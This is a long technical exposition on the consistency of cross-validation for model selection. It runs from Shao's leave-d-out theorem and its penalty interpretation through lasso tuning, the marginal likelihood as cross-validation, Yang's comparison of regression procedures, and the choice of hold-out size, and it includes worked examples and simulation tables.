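The theorem requires a consistent estimate of the noise variance, and it requires that the expected excess loss of incorrect candidates, multiplied by n, grow fast enough. The third part also requires that chance gains can exceed the penalty, which is true of normal noise. A later theorem extends these results to LOO if the largest leverage tends to zero.

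Whether LOO is consistent therefore depends largely on how many candidates are correct. With polynomials up to degree 4 as candidates, LOO finds the true model in the limit if the truth has degree 4. If the truth is a straight line, all four candidates are correct, and LOO keeps choosing among them partly by chance, even in large samples. LOO is still consistent with several correct candidates if the number q of superfluous parameters in every larger one grows with the sample size, because the gain of about q then falls further and further below the penalty of 2q.

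The leverage condition also matters, because without it LOO can choose models that are too small. Shao gives an example with many groups and a fixed number of observations in each, where the choice is between one common mean and a separate mean for every group. Suppose there are two observations per group, the noise has variance 1 and the group means vary with variance 0.75. Separate means predict better, with an expected squared error of 1.5 on new data, compared with 1.75 for the common mean. But when LOO removes an observation, only one is left to estimate that group's mean, and the expected error of separate means rises to 2. LOO therefore chooses the common mean, however many groups there are. Each observation has a leverage of about one half in the larger model, so removing one changes the fit substantially.

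### What overfitting costs in prediction

In the earlier straight-line example, suppose the noise has variance 1, the line's expected excess loss is 2/n, and the only other candidate is a quadratic. The quadratic adds z²/n to the loss, where z² is the same chi-square variable that measures its gain in fit. LOO selects the quadratic when z² is above about 2, which is when the extra term fits the most noise and adds the most loss. In those datasets it adds 3.6/n on average, compared with 1/n when the quadratic is used on every dataset.

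Averaged over all datasets, the excess loss after selection by LOO is about 2.57/n. At n = 100, the total squared error is therefore 1.0257 instead of 1.0200, an increase of about half a percent. At n = 10,000, the increase is about 0.006%.

However, the increase is about 29% of the line's excess loss at every sample size. The excess-loss ratio in the definition of asymptotic efficiency does not tend to one, because in about 16% of datasets it exceeds one by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. With BIC, the expected excess loss is about 2.20/n at n = 100 and 2.03/n at n = 10,000, approaching the best possible 2/n.

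### The lasso tuned by cross-validation

Many analysts choose variables with the lasso instead of comparing a list of subsets. The lasso estimates the coefficients β of a linear regression by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\tau\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

and the penalty τ on their absolute size sets some of them to exactly zero. K-fold cross-validation is the most popular way to choose τ. Choudhury and Das (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory of K-Fold Cross-Validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap*, proved that the resulting estimates are accurate but that the selection of variables is not consistent.

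Their theorem holds the number of covariates and the number of folds K fixed as n grows, so it does not cover LOO. It assumes that the covariates are non-random and linearly independent, and that the errors are independent with mean zero. The errors need not be normal, and their variances may differ. The sixth moments of the errors and covariates must stay bounded on average. The average products of the covariates, with and without weighting by the error variances, must converge to the same positive definite matrices in every fold.

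Under these conditions, the penalty τ that cross-validation selects grows no faster than √n. An earlier theorem by Lahiri shows that the lasso can select the right variables consistently only if τ grows faster than √n, so the cross-validated lasso cannot select them consistently. Its estimated coefficients still stay within order 1/√n of the true ones, as least-squares estimates do.

With uncorrelated, standardised covariates and noise of variance 1, for example, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by τ/n and stops if it reaches zero. The least-squares estimate of a superfluous coefficient is typically about 1/√n away from zero, so removing it with probability tending to one requires τ/n to be much larger than 1/√n. But the same penalty also shrinks every truly nonzero coefficient by τ/n, which is many times its sampling error, and this makes the predictions worse.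 Cross-validation scores the predictions, so it selects a smaller penalty and keeps some superfluous variables.

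## Why does a very large test set make cross-validation consistent?

LOO overfits because two nested correct models, both fitted to almost the whole sample, differ in real loss by only about 1/n, which is also the size of the noise in the comparison. Fitting both models to fewer observations makes the real difference larger. If the observation noise has variance 1, a superfluous coefficient adds about 1/n to the expected squared error when it is estimated from n observations, and about 1/(n − d) when it is estimated from n − d. Averaging over many splits keeps the noise in the comparison at about 1/n, so the real difference grows relative to that noise as the training set becomes a smaller share of the data.

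*Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (Shao, 1993) proved that leaving out d of the n observations at a time makes cross-validation consistent in linear regression, provided that d/n tends to one. The abstract calls this "a somewhat shocking discovery" because it contradicts the usual advice to leave out one observation at a time. In a published comment on Shao's 1997 paper, Stone recalled conjecturing in 1973 that leaving out one would be better, since those fits are closest to the fit on the whole sample.

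### What the theorem requires

The 1997 version of the theorem concerns linear models fitted by least squares. Leave-d-out is consistent if:

- the list contains a correct model whose size does not grow with n
- d/n tends to 1
- p/(n − d) tends to 0, where p is the number of parameters in the largest candidate
- the misfit of every incorrect candidate stays above some positive constant
- the splits are balanced, so that the average squares and products of the covariates in the training set and in the test set become equal in the limit, for every split.

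There are also technical conditions on the number of candidates and the moments of the noise.

The condition on p means that the training set must grow faster than the largest model. Suppose we have 100 groups of 10 observations with noise variance 1, and we are choosing between a common mean and a separate mean for each group. We fit to two observations from every group and hold out the other 800. Separate means then have an expected excess loss of 100/200, and the common mean has its misfit plus 1/200, so the common mean scores better on average when its misfit is below 0.495. When we fit to all 1,000 observations, however, separate means predict better if the misfit exceeds 0.099.

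Balance can fail when a few observations carry most of the information about a variable. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a mutation and the training set has 169 patients, about 16% of random training sets contain no carrier, so the mutation's effect cannot be estimated from them.

*Cross-validation* (2017), a French text, describes the theorem as saying that least-squares cross-validation finds the true model in the limit if and only if the training set is negligible relative to n. The "only if" part holds only when there are at least two correct candidates of fixed size, because with just one, leave-one-out is also consistent.

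### The penalty per parameter

Leave-d-out never counts parameters, but we can work out what it charges for them. Fit a correct model with p parameters to n − d observations, and its expected squared error on the held-out data is

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-d}\Big).$$

Fit the same model to all n observations, and its average squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n) in expectation. The difference between them is

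$$\sigma^2 p\Big(\frac{1}{n-d}+\frac1n\Big)=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma^2p}{n},\qquad \lambda=1+\frac{n}{n-d}.$$

So the leave-d-out score is roughly the average squared residual plus a penalty of λσ²/n for each parameter. AIC and BIC have the same form for a regression with known variance.

| Share held out | λ |
|---|---|
| One observation (LOO) | 2.00 |
| One tenth (as in 10-fold) | 2.11 |
| One fifth (as in 5-fold) | 2.25 |
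| One half | 3 |
| Four fifths | 6 |
| Nine tenths | 11 |

The usual schemes therefore stay close to AIC, and λ only becomes large when most of the data are in the test set. To match BIC, set 1 + n/(n − d) equal to log n, which gives a training set of n/(log n − 1) observations:

| n | log n | Fitted | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.69 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 28 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 169 | 831 |
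| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1,218 | 8,782 |

The share held out rises slowly, from 63% at n = 40 to 88% at n = 10,000, but the training set grows as well. The theorem does not require this choice. Training on √n observations also satisfies its conditions when p is fixed, and the penalty λ is then 1 + √n, or about 33 at n = 1,000. An analyst who used that penalty would miss many effects that BIC finds.

### Why chance gains stop mattering

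An average penalty is not enough for consistency, because the fit to the data also varies by chance. Ing, in *Cross Validation, Monte Carlo Cross Validation, and Accumulated Prediction Errors*, goes through the proof step by step. For a correct model, the score averaged over all splits is

$$\mathrm{CV}_d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i^2+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n-d}+\text{smaller terms},$$

where εᵢ is the noise in observation i. The first term is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison. The chance gain from a superfluous parameter is of order 1/n, and it is among the smaller terms because n − d is negligible relative to n. With LOO, the penalty is also of order 1/n and the chance gain can exceed it.

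Wrong models need a separate argument. For any model, the held-out error averaged over all splits is at least the average squared residual from the fit to all n observations. For a wrong model, that average exceeds the average squared noise by the misfit, apart from a term that vanishes. The true model's penalty of pσ²/(n − d) tends to zero, so in the limit cross-validation selects the true model over a wrong one.

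For the example of a superfluous mean, where the small model always predicts 0, the result is exact. Averaging over all subsets of size d, the large model has a score of s²(1 + 1/(n − d)), where s² is the usual sample variance, and the small one has a score of s²(1 − 1/n) + ȳ². Leave-d-out therefore chooses the large model when

$$\frac{n\bar y^2}{s^2}>1+\frac{n}{n-d}.$$

The left side is the square of the ordinary t-statistic, so leave-d-out is a t-test here, with a critical value that depends on d. With n = 1,000 and normal noise, the test keeps the superfluous mean 16% of the time when d = 1, 8% when d = 500 and 0.9% when d = 831.

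### Choosing the splits

These figures depend on averaging over all subsets, which is rarely feasible. When only some subsets are used, which ones are chosen can matter as much as the choice of d. Two-fold cross-validation also holds out half the data, but it chose the superfluous mean 33% of the time, compared with 8% for all half-splits. Arlot and Celisse similarly conclude, from another author's calculations for K-fold cross-validation, that the variability from the number of splits seems to matter more than the bias.

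A single split is worse still. In the same example, with normal noise, the chance of choosing the large model is

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(2\sqrt{\tfrac{n-d}{d}}\Big).$$

The error rate tends to zero as d/n tends to one, so a single split is consistent, but the rate falls very slowly. Holding out 831 of 1,000 observations once gives an error rate of 23%. Reducing it to 1% would require a test set about 4,000 times as large as the training set.

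Shao allows two ways of choosing the splits. One is the balanced scheme described earlier, called a balanced incomplete block design. In the example of the mean, balancing over pairs of observations is enough to give the same score as using every possible test set, because the squared prediction errors contain only squares and products of two observations. For instance, with seven observations, seven test sets of four can include each observation four times and each pair twice, and they give exactly the same score as all 35 possible test sets of four.

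The other way, which is easier, is to draw subsets at random. Ing's proof for this version requires finite fourth moments of the noise and a number of splits b that is large compared with (n/(n − d))². This quantity is about 7 for Shao's simulations, which used 80 splits, and about 35 when d = 831 and n = 1,000. The requirement on b ensures that the average over the random subsets is close to the average over all subsets. A single split can be consistent without meeting it, but an analyst who ignores it loses much of the benefit of a large test set.

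### Shao's three classes

Shao sorted the common selection methods by how their penalty behaves as n grows:

| Class | Penalty | Criteria | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ = 2 | AIC, Mallows's Cp | LOO, generalized cross-validation |
| 2 | λ tends to infinity | BIC | leave-d-out with d/n tending to 1 |
| 3 | λ fixed above 2 | FPE with a heavier penalty | leave-d-out with d/n tending to a share between 0 and 1 |

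(Mallows's Cp is a relative of AIC that estimates the noise variance from the largest model. Generalized cross-validation replaces every leverage in the LOO formula with their average, p/n. FPE stands for final prediction error.)

Class 1 methods suit candidate lists that contain no correct model of fixed size, and class 2 methods suit lists that contain one. Class 2 methods can also be efficient when every candidate is wrong, if every candidate's misfit stays above a positive constant, because the choice then depends mostly on misfit. They may not be efficient when larger candidates approximate the truth ever more closely, as polynomials do for eˣ.

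Shao regarded class 3 as a compromise that does worse than either class 1 or class 2 where that class is appropriate. A fixed λ of 3 or 6 makes overfitting less likely, but its probability does not go to zero. Lei used two of Shao's sets of coefficients to test five-fold cross-validation, which also trains on a fixed share of the data, and found that its rate of correct selection did not improve as n increased.

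*Model Selection Via Multifold Cross Validation* (Zhang, 1993) had already shown that leave-d-out is asymptotically equivalent to the FPE criterion. Commenting on Shao's paper, Zhang objected to the low ranking of class 3. Zhang argued that leave-d-out should be judged by the loss of a model fitted to n − d observations, because that is the loss it estimates, and expected it to be efficient by that standard. Shao's reply included a theorem that partly supports this view. If the loss function gives the same extra weight to complexity as the criterion does, a fixed λ above 2 is efficient as long as at most one candidate is correct. With several correct candidates of fixed size, it still overfits.

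Zhang's argument helps explain leave-d-out, but most analysts will use a model fitted to all their data, so the loss at n − d observations is the wrong target for them. Class 3 therefore has little asymptotic justification. The classes are less distinct in a finite sample, since BIC's penalty per parameter is only 3.69 at n = 40.

### How it does with 40 observations

Shao chose d = 25 for the 1997 simulations because it gives λ = 3.67, close to log 40. In the five-variable regression experiment, when two coefficients were nonzero, leave-25-out found the true model in 93% of datasets, compared with 48% for LOO, 57% for AIC and 80% for the criterion close to BIC. Leave-25-out found it in 95% of datasets with three nonzero coefficients and 97% with four.

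Leave-25-out did much better than a criterion with almost the same λ, probably because its real penalty was heavier than the 3.67 given by the penalty formula. The formula assumes a training set much larger than p, but here up to five coefficients had to be estimated from 15 observations. With normally distributed covariates and no intercept, for example, fitting five coefficients to 15 observations adds 5/9 of the noise variance to the expected test error, instead of the 5/15 in the formula.

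When all five coefficients were nonzero, AIC and the BIC-like criterion found the true model every time, but leave-25-out found it in only 95% of datasets. In most of its errors, it dropped the variable with the largest coefficient, 9. That variable's effect was strong enough to detect, since the BIC-like criterion never dropped it. LOO dropped it in 1.5% of datasets, which suggests that much of the information about it came from a few influential observations, and that some training sets lacked them. In the polynomial experiment, leave-25-out also had trouble with the largest model, choosing a cubic in 9% of the datasets that came from a polynomial of degree 4.

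Rao and Tibshirani, in another comment on Shao's paper, reran the regression experiment on 100 datasets per setting and also measured prediction. They added a setting in which all five coefficients were nonzero but most were smaller. Each cell gives the number of datasets in which the method found the true model, followed by the average squared error of the fitted means, summed over the 40 observations:

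| Method | Two nonzero | Five nonzero | Five nonzero, mostly smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full model | 0; 5.2 | 100; 5.2 | 100; 5.2 |
| BIC | 83; 3.0 | 100; 5.2 | 15; 6.2 |
| LOO | 22; 4.0 | 92; 7.8 | 37; 8.7 |
| Leave-25-out | 78; 2.8 | 94; 6.8 | 7; 12.1 |
| Leave-30-out | 82; 2.3 | 60; 18.6 | 0; 20.5 |

Their rates for cross-validation with two nonzero coefficients are well below Shao's, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the pattern is clear. When most coefficients are zero, a large test set improves both selection and prediction. When all coefficients are nonzero, cross-validation with a large test set drops variables that matter, which causes much larger errors than keeping a few useless ones. In the last column, the full model predicted better than every selection method.

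Rao and Tibshirani thought a test set of 25 was "unusually large" for a sample of 40 and asked what Shao would recommend in practice. Shao agreed that a heavy penalty is more sensitive to weak signals, and said that choosing a particular λ is a difficult problem that the paper does not address.

The gentle parabola from earlier shows that the sample may have to be very large before the limiting result applies. The parabola predicts better than the best straight line only when it is fitted to more than 500 observations. With n = 1,000, LOO favours the parabola on average. Leave-831-out compares the two models after fitting them to 169 observations, so it favours the line, which is neither the true model nor the better predictor at n = 1,000. If d continues to match BIC as n grows, the average score starts to favour the parabola only at a sample size of about 3,600, when the training set reaches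 500.

Stone worried that the theorem would turn into a slogan, "Delete-d (large) Good, Delete-1 Bad", and quoted a chemometrician who had already cited it without its conditions. Stone thought the more typical problem in practice was the kind that suits class 1 methods, with no natural limit to the number of terms, such as approximating the shape of the Earth by a series of polynomials.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

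BIC approximates a marginal likelihood, which involves no explicit test set. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that it is nevertheless a form of cross-validation. Let S_d be the average log-score per held-out observation over all test sets of size d, with predictions that average over the posterior given the training set. If the order of the observations carries no information, then

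$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{d=1}^{n}S_d.$$

A joint probability is a product of conditional ones, so if we predict the first observation from the prior, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, the log-scores add up to the log marginal likelihood. The total is the same for any order of the observations, so we can average over all orders. The observation in position i then has a random training set of size i − 1, and its average score is S_d with d = n − i + 1.

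We can check this with three coin tosses that give two heads and a tail. Suppose the prior on the chance of heads is uniform. With no training data, every toss has probability 1/2, so S₃ = −0.693. Training on one toss gives S₂ = −0.868, and training on two gives S₁ = −0.924. The sum is −2.485, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, 1/12.

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes this result as choosing the number of held-out observations uniformly at random, then choosing a random split of that size. LOO always holds out one observation, whereas the marginal likelihood gives equal weight to every held-out size from 1 to n, so about half of its terms come from training sets smaller than n/2.

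This also explains BIC's penalty. In a regular model, estimating a parameter from m observations lowers the expected log-score on the next observation by about 1/(2m). Adding up these losses for m from 1 to n gives about ½ log n, or log n on the scale of −2 times the log-likelihood. LOO instead adds up n losses, all at m = n − 1, which gives about 1 on that scale. The optimism of the fit adds the other 1 in AIC's penalty of 2. Ing proves a version for squared error, in which each observation in a series is predicted from the earlier ones. The total squared error of a correct model is then the sum of the squared noise plus σ²p log n and smaller terms, and choosing the model with the smallest total is consistent.

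The early terms also make the marginal likelihood sensitive to the prior. The term S_n involves no training data, so it measures only how well the prior predicts the data. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from the line 1 + 0.5x with noise of variance 1, and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. When the prior variance of the slope and the curvature was 0.1, the Bayes factor favoured the line over the constant by about 26 to 1. On the same data, when the prior variance was 10,000, it favoured the constant by about 7 to 1.

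Their remedy is to leave out the terms with the smallest training sets, for example those with less than 10% of the data. The line then had the best score again under the vague prior. On a common scale, the line's lead over the quadratic shrank as larger test sets were excluded from the sum. It was 1.39 with test sets of up to 90% of the data, 0.40 with up to 50%, and 0.18 with up to 10%.

### Many variables

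Shao's theorem requires the largest candidate model to have far fewer parameters than there are observations. With more variables than observations, analysts usually run the lasso or a similar method, which produces a sequence of models as its penalty changes, and choose among them by K-fold cross-validation. Small test sets are one reason this procedure keeps too many variables, and Feng and Yu (2013), in *The restricted consistency property of leave-nv-out cross-validation*, give another. Each fold produces its own sequence of penalties and models, so the tenth model in one fold may have different variables from the tenth in another, and the average of their scores is not the score of any one model.

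Their procedure fixes the list first:

1. Run the lasso (or another such method) on all the data and record the variables in each model along the way.
2. Draw random splits with a small training set and a large test set.
3. Refit every recorded model to each training set without a penalty, and score it on the test set.
4. Average the scores and choose the best model.

The training set must grow without limit but become a negligible share of n. If the recorded list contains at least one correct model, then under further conditions, which allow the number of candidates to grow, the method selects the smallest correct model on the list with probability tending to one. Feng and Yu call this restricted consistency because the list may lack the model with exactly the relevant variables. For example, if variables 1 to 5 matter and the only correct models on the list contain variables 1 to 6 and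 1 to 7, the target is the model with six variables.

In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 variables, models selected with larger training sets included more useless variables but missed fewer relevant ones. The best training size was 23 for linear regression and 106 for logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and it needs more data for the same accuracy because each outcome carries less information. A wide range of training sizes did better than ten-fold cross-validation, AIC and BIC.

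The penalty formula helps explain why such a small training set worked for linear regression. Among 1,000 independent useless variables, the largest chance gain in twice the log-likelihood is typically between 11 and 12. BIC's penalty at n = 500 is 6.2, which is too small to exclude the variable with that gain. Training on 23 observations gives a penalty λ of about 23, which is large enough to exclude it.

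### Quantile and expectile regression

Recent work extends the theorem to other loss functions. Quantile regression estimates the median or another quantile of the response, and penalizes absolute errors above and below the prediction at different rates. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-selection consistency of linear quantile regression by validation set approach*, proved that cross-validation with this loss can consistently select the right variables, whether the number of parameters is fixed or growing. As in ordinary regression, one crucial requirement is that the test set's size be asymptotically equivalent to n.

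Expectile regression does the same with squared errors, and includes least squares as the symmetric case. In *Model selection by cross-validation in an expectile linear regression*, Bousselmi and Ciuperca (2026) proved that cross-validation is consistent when the training set grows but the test set grows faster. Their theorems cover a fixed number of variables and, under stronger conditions on the covariates, a number that grows more slowly than the training set.

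Their simulations use a single split, and selection converges slowly as the test share grows. With 500 observations, normal noise, one relevant variable and one superfluous one, least squares excluded the superfluous variable in 57% of datasets when the test share was 20%, in 75% when it was 80%, and in 78% when it was 90%. The single-split formula above gives 58%, 75% and 81%. It also implies that more data will not help if the test share stays fixed. In another experiment with a test share of 80%, least squares excluded 73%, 70% and 75% of superfluous variables at n = 100, 500 and 1,000.

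Bousselmi and Ciuperca got much better results by fitting the training set with the adaptive lasso, which penalizes small coefficients more heavily than large ones. With normal noise and seven variables, the expectile and least-squares versions then excluded every superfluous variable, even when the test set was only 20% of the data. The improvement therefore came from the lasso and not from the large test set.

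Cross-validation with a small training set can also drop relevant variables. With 100 observations and strongly skewed noise, expectile regression kept 85% of the relevant variables when the test set was 80% of the data, and 81% when it was 90%. For median regression, the share fell from 98% to 92%. Bousselmi and Ciuperca also applied the methods to 546 measurements of how toxic chemicals are to water fleas, using 20% of the data for training. Cross-validated median regression dropped a molecular connectivity index whose coefficient was 4.7 standard errors from zero in a median regression on all the data.

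## How large should the test set be outside Shao's setting?

Shao's theorem applies to lists of linear models. Analysts also use cross-validation to compare learning procedures, such as a straight-line fit and a smoothing spline (a curve whose flexibility depends on a tuning parameter). These comparisons often work with a much smaller test set than Shao's condition that d/n tend to one requires. The right size depends on the procedures and on how the analyst will use the result.

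### Naming the better procedure or predicting well

Yang (2007), in *Consistency of Cross Validation for Comparing Regression Procedures*, points out that success at identifying the better of two procedures does not in general guarantee success at predicting well, or vice versa. An online forecasting competition has to identify the better procedure to name a winner, while a company that only needs good forecasts can use either procedure if the two are nearly tied. When two nested regressions are both correct, for example, any reasonable selection rule gives an estimate that converges to the true function, but the rule may keep choosing the larger regression in a fixed share of datasets.

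Ding and colleagues advise holding out a third or even half of the data when an analyst needs to identify the best procedure. For prediction alone, they think the test set can be much smaller. They consider LOO the least trustworthy scheme for comparing procedures but prefer it for tuning a traditional nonparametric regression when the aim is prediction.

### Why the slower procedure matters

Yang studied the first task. One procedure is asymptotically better than another if, in large samples, the other's loss almost certainly exceeds its own by at least some fixed fraction. Cross-validation is consistent if its probability of choosing the better procedure tends to one. This definition doesn't require a true model, but it applies only when one procedure is asymptotically better than the other.

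Let r_m be the typical root-mean-square distance between the true function and a procedure's estimate after fitting to m observations, and take the procedure for which this distance shrinks more slowly. For well-behaved procedures, a single split into n − d training and d test observations is consistent if both parts grow without limit and

$$\sqrt{d}\;r_{n-d}\to\infty.$$

This follows from the same comparison of signal and noise that Lei used for the superfluous mean. The true difference in squared-error loss between the two procedures is of order r². The noise in the comparison comes from each test observation's noise multiplied by the gap between the two predictions. That gap is at most of order r, so averaging over d observations reduces the noise to order r/√d. The ratio of the true difference to the noise is therefore of order √d · r.

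A correct parametric model has r_m of order m^(−1/2), and nonparametric procedures converge more slowly. The condition on d therefore depends on the slower of the two rates:

| Slower rate | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| m^(−1/2) | two correct regressions | d/(n − d) → ∞ |
| m^(−2/5) | a smoother, for a curve with two derivatives | d/(n − d)^(4/5) → ∞ |
| m^(−1/4) | a smoother, for a rougher curve | d/(n − d)^(1/2) → ∞ |
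| no convergence | a straight line fitted to a curve | d → ∞ |

The first row is Shao's condition. In the other rows, the training and test sets can be of the same order, and the test set can even become a negligible share of the data.

Suppose a correct straight line, with rate m^(−1/2), is compared with a smoother whose rate is m^(−1/4). The smoother converges more slowly, so the third row applies, and Yang shows that a test set of √n log n observations is enough. That is 921 out of 10,000, or about 13,800 out of a million. Two smoothers that both converge at m^(−1/4) need no larger a test set, provided that one is asymptotically better. Procedures with equal rates therefore don't always need a dominant test set. Shao's setting requires one because two correct regressions converge so fast that they are hard to separate.

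The results in the table are asymptotic. With a half-and-half split, √d · r grows like n^(1/4) in the third row but only like n^(1/10) in the second, where doubling it takes about a thousand times as much data. "Well-behaved" also excludes procedures whose errors are concentrated in small regions. Few test observations fall in such regions, so comparing these procedures may require a larger test set than the table suggests.

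### Voting and averaging

Yang's theorem concerns a single split, and Yang extends it to many splits by voting. Each split counts as one vote for the procedure with the smaller test error, and the procedure with more votes is selected. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, voting is consistent whenever a single split is, because the expected share of splits that favour the better procedure equals the probability that a single split favours it. If that probability tends to one, so does the share, and the better procedure gets a majority.

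The usual alternative to voting is to average the errors over the splits before comparing them. Yang conjectures that averaging and voting are generally consistent in the same cases. In the example of the superfluous mean, Yang proved that averaging over every possible split is consistent only if d/(n − d) tends to infinity, so using more splits does not remove the need for a large test set there.

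Yang's simulations compared a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline on data from three curves, with n between 100 and 1,600 and 200 datasets per setting:

- When the truth was a straight line, more data did not improve the choice at any fixed split. The line and the quadratic were both correct.
- When the truth was slightly curved, the choice tended to improve with n. The main competition was then between the quadratic and the more slowly converging spline.
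- When the truth was a line with a narrow dip, cross-validation had little difficulty even with only a tenth of the data held out. Only the spline could fit the dip.

Averaging over 100 random splits did best overall, and a single split was clearly worse. Voting did poorly in the straight-line case when the test set was small, but improved sharply as the share of data used for testing rose. In the other two cases, voting did about as well as averaging or better.

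Yang recommends splitting the data in half when at least one procedure is nonparametric. An analyst who does not know whether the truth is a line or a curve needs a split that works for both. If two parametric fits might both be correct, the test set must be much larger than the training set. Ding and colleagues describe letting d/(n − d), the ratio of test to training size, tend to infinity as generally safe. They also report a proof that, under some further conditions, such a split makes cross-validation consistent for choosing between AIC and BIC.

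### The cross-validation paradox

Ding and colleagues show that adding both training and test data can make it harder to tell which procedure is better, and call this the cross-validation paradox. It can happen even though more training data make each procedure more accurate and more test data make each error estimate more precise.

They generated data from y = x₁ + 2x₂ + noise, with independent standard normal covariates and noise, and compared a regression on x₁ and x₂ with one that also included an irrelevant x₃. They started with 20 training and 80 test observations, then added 50 to each set at every step. At each size they averaged the test errors over 100 random splits, and they repeated the experiment 1,000 times. As the total sample size rose from 100 to 500, the share of repetitions that selected the correct model fell from 98.3% to 92.5%.

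The penalty formula λ = 1 + n/(n − d) explains the decline. Adding equal numbers to both sets lowered the test share from 80% to 56%, and λ fell with it. If cross-validation keeps x₃ whenever a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds λ, the predicted accuracy is close to what Ding and colleagues observed:

| n | Training | Test | λ | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
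| 100 | 20 | 80 | 6.00 | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 200 | 70 | 130 | 3.86 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 300 | 120 | 180 | 3.50 | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 400 | 170 | 230 | 3.35 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 220 | 280 | 3.27 | 93.0% | 92.5% |

The expected squared error that the useless coefficient adds fell from roughly 1/20 to about 1/220, so the difference between the two regressions shrank faster than the larger test set could make the comparison more precise. If the training and test sets kept growing by equal numbers of observations, λ would approach 3 and the accuracy would level off at about 92%. With 500 observations, fitting to only 50 of them would have given a λ of 11 and a predicted accuracy of 99.9%.

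### Rankings at n − d and at n

A small training set helps here because the smaller regression is better at every sample size. In other comparisons, such as the gentle parabola against the straight line, the ranking changes with the amount of training data, and cross-validation estimates the ranking for n − d training points.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, give an example with real data. They predicted the age of 4,177 abalone (a type of shellfish) from eight measurements, using a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The mean squared errors were:

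| Held out | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| One fifth | 4.94 | 4.67 |
| One half | 4.96 | 5.06 |

Linear regression barely improved after 2,000 observations, while the random forest was still improving. An analyst who split the data in half would have picked linear regression, even though the random forest predicted better when trained on nearly all the data. Linear regression's lead of 0.10 at the even split is small enough that chance may have contributed. This result does not contradict Yang's theorem, which assumes a sample large enough for the ranking to have settled, but an analyst cannot easily tell whether a sample is that large.

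Ding and colleagues provide an early illustration with neural networks, from 2018. They took 70,000 images of handwritten digits and set aside 35,000 to measure the true performance of whichever network cross-validation selected. The other 35,000 served for training and validation, with ten random splits at each ratio. The six candidates were tiny. Four had a single hidden layer of 17 to 20 nodes, and the other two had extra layers of only 2 or 4 nodes. The selected network's accuracy was:

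| Ratio | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.2% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

They define the ratio as the number of test images divided by the number of training images. By that definition, a ratio of 0.95 is nearly an even split, with about 17,900 training images, and a ratio of 0.9 leaves about 18,400. This small difference is unlikely to explain a drop of 18 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a training set that was too small, which would make more sense if the ratio were the share of images held out, because the training sets would then have had 1,750 and 3,500 images.

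Under either reading, the smallest test share gave the best result. The accuracies at 0.5 and 0.1 are identical, which suggests that the same fitted network was selected both times. The 72% probably reflects a poor choice of network, possibly one with a very narrow layer. The experiment covers one dataset and six similar candidates, so it supports the theory only weakly.

### Choosing the hold-out size for a given dataset

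McAlinn and Takanashi propose choosing d separately for each dataset and procedure. Let E(d) be the expected excess loss after fitting to n − d observations, and let σ² be the noise variance. They choose the d that minimises

$$E(d)+\frac{4\sigma^2}{d}\,E(d).$$

The first term rises with d because the training set shrinks. The second is the variance of the estimated excess loss on a single test set, and it falls as the test set grows. The variance formula is exact for symmetric noise of constant variance. For asymmetric noise, there is a proven upper bound with 16 in place of 4. Averaging over folds cannot raise the variance, so the formula is conservative for K-fold cross-validation.

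To estimate E(d), they draw a curve through the errors from LOO, five-fold and two-fold cross-validation and subtract σ². The data do not reveal σ² without further assumptions, so the analyst has to supply a value. For the abalone data, the best test sets had these sizes:

| Assumed σ² | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 221 | 143 |
| 0.1 | 473 | 260 |
| 1 | 951 | 450 |

Five-fold cross-validation would hold out 835 observations. Across five datasets of 167 to 32,561 observations, most of the best test-set sizes corresponded to between 4 and 20 folds, a range that includes the conventional choices of 5 and 10. Neither leave-one-out nor two-fold cross-validation was ever best.

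The criterion adds a squared error to the variance of a squared error, which has different units. Measuring age in months instead of years would multiply the first term by 144 and the second by 20,736, which would change the recommended test set. McAlinn and Takanashi acknowledge that σ² also acts as a setting for how much the analyst minds uncertainty, so their method is better suited to checking whether a conclusion holds across different values of K than to finding one correct value.

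The criterion also evaluates one procedure at a time. A fair comparison needs the same split for both procedures, but the two abalone procedures have different best test set sizes. The noise in a comparison depends on how much the two procedures' predictions differ, which the criterion does not measure.

Their genomics example shows why an analyst who wants an explanation should still try several values of K. They used a lasso-type regression to attribute mutations in tumours to known mutational processes. The held-out error barely changed with K, but the best K by their criterion fell from 100 to 2 as the assumed σ² increased. Three processes counted as reliably present (selected in at least 70% of tumours) when K was 5 but not when K was 2. This difference would matter little for forecasting, but it would change a biologist's conclusions about what had caused the mutations.

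### Confidence intervals for a comparison

Analysts often attach a confidence interval to the difference between two cross-validated errors and treat the difference as real if the interval excludes zero. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that the theory behind such intervals can fail for a comparison of two procedures even when it holds for each one separately.

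The standard theory requires a form of stability. With m training observations, let γ be the mean squared change in the loss on a test observation when one training observation is replaced by a fresh one, excluding any change common to all test observations. Let s² be the variance of the expected loss across test observations. The usual interval is valid in large samples if mγ/s² tends to zero. For a single procedure, s² usually converges to a positive constant because the noise remains as m grows. In a comparison, the loss is the difference between the two procedures' losses, so s² shrinks as their predictions become more alike.

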